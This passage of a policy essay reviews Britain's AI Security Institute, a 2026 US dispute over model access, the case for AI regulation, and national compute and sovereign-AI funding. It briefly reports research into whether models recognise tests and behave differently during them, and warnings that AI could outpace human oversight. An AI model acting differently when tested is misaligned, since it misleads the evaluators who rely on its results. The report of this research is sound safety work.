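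In 2025 AISI also published a study which found that chatbots can swing people's political opinions, as The New York Times reported. Its researchers are examining whether models recognise a test and behave differently during it, which could make them look safer in AISI's tests than they would be in use. Both questions are closer to the frontier research Phillips had in mind than pre-release testing is, because the answers apply to more than one company's model.

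AISI also publishes broader surveys, such as its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of testing, according to Greenberg's *AI Security Institute Reveals Capabilities of Advanced AI*. It has more than £15 million in grants for outside research on making AI safer, and it gives away Inspect, its software for evaluating models, so that other researchers can build on it.

### Seventeen days without access

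On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had already held back a model called Mythos 5.1, which it was offering only to a group of American organisations. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

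The White House backed down on 11 October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that American developers may now share models with AISI early without displeasing the administration, though they are still not required to.

AISI had done nothing wrong, and in April its relations with Anthropic had been good enough to win access that no other foreign government had. Its expertise gave it influence with the companies, but the decision in September was made by a government that had its own reasons for wanting to go first.

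### AISI against Sentinel's red lines

Macon-Cooney and colleagues set four conditions for Sentinel and expected it to fail if the government broke any of them. AISI clearly does not meet the first, on funding. Its £66 million a year is about a fifteenth of the £1 billion DeepMind yardstick, and frontier companies' costs have risen since. ARIA is due to receive £1.2 billion over the four years in which AISI gets £240 million. AISI's budget is enough for testing, as the Mythos work showed, but it would not pay for training frontier models.

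AISI does little better on freedom. It is a directorate of a government department, so ministers could merge, redirect or close it without a vote, whereas ARIA was created by an Act of Parliament passed in 2022. AISI's pay is limited to £145,000 for everyone except senior leaders. It has still recruited many people who turned down multimillion-dollar packages elsewhere, which suggests it can manage with the limit, at least while people see the job as a "tour of duty", though the limit may matter more when AISI tries to keep its staff.

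The third condition was a technical leader, such as the head of a frontier company's laboratory. AISI's technical leaders have usually been one level below the top. Its founding director, Oliver Ilott, was a government official, while the chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Beaumont was a closer match because he had run an AI research laboratory, according to AISI, but he was only an interim director. Henry de Zoete replaced him in August 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) describes de Zoete as a long-standing government adviser who had founded a technology start-up. Phillips wanted one person with both technical skill and entrepreneurial experience. Of these, de Zoete's background offers mainly the second.

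The technical leadership below him was changing at the same time. Irving had left by the summer. Jade Leung, who had previously led OpenAI's governance team, stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In October the AI Security Institute was inviting expressions of interest in the job of research director. Nate Burnikell, the new chief strategy officer, provides some continuity because he was head of safety in the Taskforce and later helped to run AISI's research. AISI partly met this condition in 2025 and was further from meeting it by late 2026.

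Information security is the hardest of the four to judge, since a careful organisation would not publish its defences. It is a good sign that AISI works closely with the intelligence agencies, and that Anthropic trusted it with a model the company considered too dangerous to release. AISI also has less to lose than Sentinel would have had, because it owns no frontier model that a thief could copy. A leak of its unpublished methods for defeating safeguards would still be serious.

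By the red lines in the Sentinel proposal, AISI should have failed. It did not, because it took on a narrower job than Sentinel's. The red lines were sound advice for a laboratory meant to keep Britain close to the cutting edge, but they did not predict well how much a testing body could do.

### Would a law do better?

Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" in its 2024 election manifesto. By December 2026 the government had not delivered it. The Tony Blair Institute, which published the Sentinel proposal, had meanwhile argued in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* for a narrow bill that would build on companies' voluntary commitments and stay as consistent as possible with American and European rules.

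Ritchie makes the critics' case in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, arguing that AISI is excellent at warning of danger but that the UK lacks the means to act on its warnings. Companies cooperate today because they get free testing from experts. They may reconsider as models grow more dangerous, particularly if a warning from AISI could later be used to sue them for negligence. Ritchie wants a regulator to enforce safety principles that most frontier companies have already accepted, including testing before release.

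Companies might stop being frank with AISI if a regulator could use what they said against them. To prevent this, Ritchie proposes keeping AISI and the regulator separate, with strict limits on what they share. Financial regulation faced a similar problem, and companies already trust AISI not to pass their secrets to the competition and communications regulators. This separation seems workable, although a company with something to hide would have less reason to disclose it under any regime with penalties.

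Defenders of the voluntary system point to its results. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, credit trust in AISI for the early access to Mythos and consider that access an asset for national security and growth. Britain got this access without a statute, and a statute alone would not have supplied people who could build a 32-step cyber range.

That was in July. In November, after the White House's intervention, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) warned in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI could no longer take such access for granted. They want AISI to do more work that does not depend on early access, such as setting standards for British companies that test AI. They also suggest research with ARIA on ways to verify what AI developers are doing, which would address Phillips's objection that nobody could verify a halt.

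A law would not have solved the problem in September. British rules could bind companies that want to sell models in Britain, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to Americans. A law would help more if a company were about to launch a model in Britain and AISI found something alarming. At present ministers can only try to persuade the company to wait. With a regulator they could block the British launch, though not the training of the model or its use abroad.

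The critics are therefore right that AISI does not give the state control, but it does give the state knowledge it would otherwise lack, as its defenders argue. Phillips's laboratory would have cost far more and added a British model that no foreign government could withhold, but it would have had no more right than AISI to inspect American models.

Some people close to AISI's work doubt that testing can make the most advanced systems safe. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, the Labour MP Alex Sobel quotes Irving as saying that the best plan is not to build superintelligent AI yet and that "the world should try hard to realise that plan". Sobel used the remark to support a bill he planned to table in September to ban the development of superintelligence in Britain and commit the government to seeking a worldwide ban. Irving's "yet" makes his position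 more cautious than the bill. His view still carries weight because he led AISI's science, but AISI has no means of carrying out such a plan.

### AISI under Burnham

Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and reorganised the parts of government around AISI. Cavanaugh and Singer refer to a newly expanded Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, though AISI's website still named its old department at the end of November. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now sits in Cabinet. Ilott went on to lead a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026), and Leung advises it on security. These changes brought AISI's former leaders closer to the prime minister but left AISI's powers the same.

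At the end of November, AISI's de Zoete and Burnikell sent Burnham a public letter. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AISI believed, without being certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

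He said controlling AI would be the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20 group of large economies, and he hoped its members would sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027. Phillips had needed months to get a hearing for rapid Covid tests, but by 2026 the government's own AI institute could warn the prime minister and have him repeat the warning to Parliament. Acting on the warning would require agreement from Donald Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

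## National computing power and sovereign AI, 2023 to 2026

Phillips's first proposal was for national supercomputers "comparable to leading US private labs". Britain has since built two large AI supercomputers and promised more, but it is further behind those labs than it was when he wrote. Ministers dropped the word "sovereign" in 2023 and have since revived it, but they mean something more modest by it than Phillips did.

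### The money and the machines

The March 2023 Budget included roughly £900 million for computing. Of this, £100 million was for the AI Research Resource, a pool of AI supercomputers for researchers, and about £800 million was for an exascale machine, the class of supercomputer to which Phillips had compared OpenAI's. In June, the Blair–Hague report by Macon-Cooney and colleagues recommended a larger AI Research Resource, with 30,000 accelerators (GPUs and similar AI chips), and exascale capacity by the end of 2023 instead of 2026. That deadline was six months away, and the exascale project still had no supplier three years later.

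On the first day of the Bletchley summit, ministers tripled the AI Research Resource's funding to £300 million. UKRI, the national research funding body, said in *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* that the money would give Dawn, in Cambridge, over 1,000 Intel GPUs by the end of 2023 and Isambard-AI, in Bristol, over 5,000 GPUs by summer 2024. Isambard-AI was about a year late. On 30 June 2025 the UK government (2025) still said that the machine, with 5,444 Nvidia H100 chips, would "soon be fully operational". Even so, the project was quick by the standards of British public building, and Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, reports that consultants whom the government hired to evaluate the programme called the speed "remarkable".

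Together the two machines have about 6,500 chips, roughly a fifth of the Blair–Hague target, but the chips are better than those of early 2023. In the arithmetic normally used for training, an H100 is about three times as fast as its predecessor, the A100, so Isambard-AI is equivalent to about 17,000 A100s. That is still fewer than the 25,000 chips that Phillips's figures imply OpenAI was using when he wrote the essay.

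The Conservative government chose Edinburgh as its preferred site for the exascale machine in 2023, and Labour cancelled the project in 2024, soon after taking office. The two parties then argued at length about whether anyone had ever allocated the money. In June 2025 Labour revived the project with up to £750 million. The science department (DSIT) planned to have the machine running in early 2027, according to its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025).

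The new national supercomputer will start at least a year later than that. Mark Parsons, who directs EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, and chairs the group buying the machine, wrote in the centre's autumn newsletter (EPCC, 2026) that bidding had opened at the end of July 2026. He expected a winner in early 2027 and the service to start in the first quarter of 2028. UKRI was closing ARCHER2, the national machine it replaces, more than 12 months before the new one arrives, a decision Parsons called inexplicable.

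The Edinburgh supercomputer will be able to run AI, but it is mainly a replacement machine for scientists who need to run simulations, and Phillips would not have seen it as an answer to OpenAI. EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) lists aircraft engineering, extreme weather and drug discovery among the machine's uses.

Most of the planned growth in AI computing is in the AI Research Resource. DSIT promised over £1 billion to expand it twenty-fold, from 21 "AI exaflops" in 2025 to 420 by 2030, through new supercomputers and rented cloud capacity. AI exaflops measure a chip's fastest and least precise arithmetic, so although these numbers are far larger than the exaflop in Phillips's essay, they are not directly comparable to it.

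In June 2026 ministers published the AI Hardware Plan. Awani's *UK peruntuk AS$1 bilion bangunkan superkomputer nasional dengan AI* (2026), a Malaysian news report, reports that the plan includes a new £750 million for a national AI supercomputer. DSIT had already provisionally allocated £750 million for Edinburgh and the same amount for expanding the AI Research Resource from 2027, so it is unclear how much of the money is additional.

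### The gap in 2026

Phillips measured his 25-fold gap in GPUs, but companies now rarely publish chip counts, so electrical power is a better basis for comparison. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimated the capacity of the largest operating site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at 946 megawatts.

An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network. At that rate, the 6,500 chips in Bristol and Cambridge need about 9 megawatts. The Edinburgh machine will have 24 megawatts available.

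| | British public machines | Private comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Fewer than 1,000 GPUs | About 25,000 GPUs training one OpenAI model | At least 25 |
| Late 2026 | About 9 MW in Bristol and Cambridge | 946 MW at Colossus 2 | About 105 |
| Early 2028, if Colossus 2 stops growing | About 33 MW, including Edinburgh | 946 MW at Colossus 2 | About 29 |

The gap has therefore widened about fourfold when measured by power. It has probably widened more when measured by computation, because the newest chips do roughly twice as much work per watt as an H100. That would put the ratio closer to 200.

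The 2023 and 2026 figures are not quite comparable, because Phillips counted the chips behind a single model, whereas a site like Colossus 2 can do several jobs at once. But the power ratio would fall back to 25 only if a single training run used less than a quarter of the site, and Colossus 2 is only one site.

The planned expansion will not close the gap. If Colossus 2 really had about 200 times the computing power of the AI Research Resource in 2026, a twenty-fold increase by 2030 would bring the resource to about a tenth of Colossus 2's 2026 level. DSIT expected demand for frontier compute to grow 10,000-fold by the end of the decade. Even if that forecast is a hundred times too high, Britain will fall further behind.

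Britain nevertheless has computing power that it lacked in 2023. If OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 A100s for three months, Isambard-AI could do the same amount of computing in a little over four months with no other users.

### Who decides what runs on them

Others are always using this computing power. UKRI manages access on behalf of ministers, according to its *AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute*. It allocates time on the machines mostly through open competitions. In the largest of these, UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, a project can request up to 1.4 million GPU-hours over six or 12 months. That is about 3% of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year, and a twelfth of what the GPT-4 run above would need. A competition for early-stage products caps each project at 150,000 GPU-hours, and UKRI favours projects that serve the government's missions, such as growth and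 clean energy.

DSIT's stated principles are closer to Phillips's. It wanted "big bets over small wins" and said it would not spread capacity thinly. It divided access into a general track, a track for scientific missions such as fusion and medical research, and dedicated tracks for AISI and for the Sovereign AI Unit, a new body that backs British companies. But DSIT created no equivalent of Phillips's advisory group of frontier technologists. Its Compute Community Forum, made up of operators, scientists and other users, was to advise on what to buy. Use of the two machines was also spread much more widely than a few big bets, with 43 universities running 414 projects in the period the consultants studied.

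The spread of projects has been good for British science. About two-fifths of users told the consultants that access had led to innovations, products or services, and a companion study estimated a return of £6 for every £1 of public spending. The government commissioned both studies, and users who get free computing have reason to praise it. Still, nothing in the evaluation suggests the machines have stood idle or been wasted.

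AISI's share of the computing capacity is unknown. In 2023 UKRI promised its predecessor, the Taskforce, "priority access". DSIT later guaranteed AISI its own track and let it decide how to use the capacity, but did not specify the track's size. This may not have mattered so far, because AISI needs less capacity than a laboratory that trains frontier models. It could soon matter, because a guarantee of unspecified size gives AISI little protection when the machine is full, and the consultants found signs that demand was beginning to strain capacity as the Sovereign AI Unit brought in start-ups.

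Forecasts of demand need care too. Technopolis, another consultancy, estimated for the government that Britain uses 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year and will want 1.1 trillion a year by 2031. It also found that national programmes meet about 15% of current demand. Isambard-AI can supply only about 48 million hours a year, or roughly 0.1% of the lower estimate of current use, so the 15% cannot be a share of those hours. It more likely reflects Technopolis's survey, which the consultancy warned leaned towards people who already use the national machines. Supplying 1.1 trillion hours a year would take about 125 million H100s running day and night, and they would need several times Britain's peak electricity supply. Better chips will reduce these figures, but most of the computing would still have to happen abroad, if it happened at all.

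### Sovereign AI returns

DSIT gave the Sovereign AI Unit up to £500 million and a mission to secure Britain's future "as a sovereign AI nation". *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), from ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, lists the Unit's three objectives, none of which is safety: investing in British companies that could become national champions, creating British AI assets, and making Britain the partner of choice for frontier AI companies. In an early project, the Unit put £8 million into a dataset for drug discovery. It also signed partnerships with Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere. DSIT said these gave Britain a "stake" in frontier AI, although they are not binding.

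In February 2026 the fund had "yet to invest a penny", according to The Spectator Australia's *Is Keir Starmer prepared for the AI-pocalypse?* (2026). Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, relaunched it in April as Sovereign AI, a venture fund that also offers companies fast visas and free time on the national supercomputers. By the end of that month it had invested in Callosum, which builds AI infrastructure, and in Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, one of the main figures behind DeepMind's early successes.

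The fund's £500 million (about $670 million) is near the bottom of the range that Clifford expected in 2023 for the cost of the models after GPT-4. The fund could help start a good company, but it could not pay for a British frontier laboratory.

In a speech reproduced in Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* (2026), Kendall defined sovereignty as reducing excessive dependence and gaining leverage, and ruled out going it alone. She shared Phillips's worry about concentration, saying that five companies controlled 70% of the world's AI compute, up from about 60% a year earlier. She proposed to make Britain indispensable in a few parts of the industry. She praised AISI, but called proposals to pause AI "a double betrayal" of British talent and interests.

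Burnham added the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce on 24 July 2026. Its chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister. As chief scientific adviser in 2020, he had backed Phillips's case for rapid Covid tests. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* describes the taskforce's remit as transforming public services and unlocking growth, and its "fundamental purpose" as directing and carrying out the government's AI strategy. Ministers announced no budget for it and did not list safety among its aims, though they said responsibility for AISI would move to the same central office.

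The remit closely resembles the one Sunak gave the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, before Hogarth turned that body towards testing. Both governments cited the Vaccine Taskforce as their model. But Burnham already has a safety institute, AISI, so his Taskforce can concentrate on growth. The remit does not settle whether the Taskforce will listen to AISI when growth and safety conflict.

### What should Britain build?

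Hardly anyone now argues for Phillips's first proposal as he wrote it. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) advised the incoming government not to try to out-build the United States or China, because money is short, energy is expensive and data centres are unpopular. The Spectator Australia reported that the Tony Blair Institute, which published the call for 30,000 accelerators, has since said that Britain should not compete to train frontier models. When the government gave £60 million to AI laboratories at Oxford and University College London in June 2026, *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026) described the approach as a recognition that Britain could not match big technology companies on cash and compute.

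They differ over how much computing power is enough. Chatham House wants enough capacity on British soil for critical inference, which means running the trained models that essential services rely on. Any spare capacity would go to start-ups, universities and a technology project shared with other middle powers. This would cost much less than matching Colossus 2, but nobody can say whether Britain is close to it, because neither Chatham House nor the government has published a figure for what critical services need.

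In *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, written for the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, Coleman and Lawrence ask the Taskforce to publish such a figure within six months. They want Britain to have a lasting guarantee, before the next general election, that it will keep its access to advanced AI. They cite June 2026, when Donald Trump put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and Britain, including AISI, lost access for three weeks. They propose "compute for access" deals, in which American companies get good terms for building data centres in Britain and promise access to their models in return. The companies would then have money at stake in Britain and a reason to lobby Washington if it cut off access again.

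Britain does not have much to trade. Its data centres had 1.8 gigawatts of operating capacity in 2025, less than twice that of Colossus 2, and The Spectator Australia reported that the country was on course to miss its target of 6 gigawatts of AI-ready capacity by 2030. Industrial electricity costs four times as much as in America. Coleman and Lawrence cite an estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre is worth 19% less in Britain, mostly because a grid connection takes ten months longer. They want the Taskforce to have powers to speed up connections, which would help, but the good terms would probably still amount to a subsidy. A contract with Anthropic also could not have overridden an American export control. DSIT's test of sovereignty is that capacity should be physically in Britain, but a model running in a British data centre still belongs to its American developer.

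Their fallback proposal is stronger. It would let public systems switch to open models, which anyone can download and run, on machines under British control. Once Britain has the chips and a copy of the model, nobody abroad can easily withdraw either. The proposal also supplies the model that Chatham House's plan lacks, without which its spare chips would be no use in an emergency. An open model might be less capable than the best American one, but it would still be useful to a hospital that had lost its usual system.

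ai@cam places less weight on hardware. It argues that Britain already has the policies it needs but fails to join them up: the government funds research and computing, then buys its own AI from foreign suppliers. It would have the NHS and other public bodies act as early customers for British firms, use competition policy to prevent lock-in, and require foreign partners to share knowledge. The AI Council made a similar case for public purchasing in 2022. Its appeal is that it redirects money the state will spend anyway, which could far exceed Sovereign AI's £500 million. But buying British does little for independence if the British product runs on an American model. The firms that lost access to Anthropic's model in June were British too. ai@cam's support for open models is therefore essential to its plan.

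In an essay from around the start of 2024, the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, argued that British governments had been so keen to rank third in the world in AI that they never explained what a domestic AI industry was for. Britain's claim to third place was also fragile. The country ranked tenth in computing capacity in 2023, with 1.4% of the world's total, down from third in 2005. Excluding DeepMind reduced its share of citations among the top 100 recent AI papers from 7.2% to 1.9%.

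Rankings have indeed proved a poor goal. Isambard-AI was the eleventh most powerful supercomputer in the world in November 2025 and fifteenth a year later, while Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th, though both were as useful as before. The critique is less convincing as an argument against buying computers at all, given what 43 universities have done with these two. AI Now was more convincing about political instability, citing a count of 11 growth plans or industrial strategies between 2010 and 2023, under nine business secretaries and seven chancellors. The Edinburgh machine has continued the pattern and, if it opens on its current schedule, will have taken almost five years, under three prime ministers.
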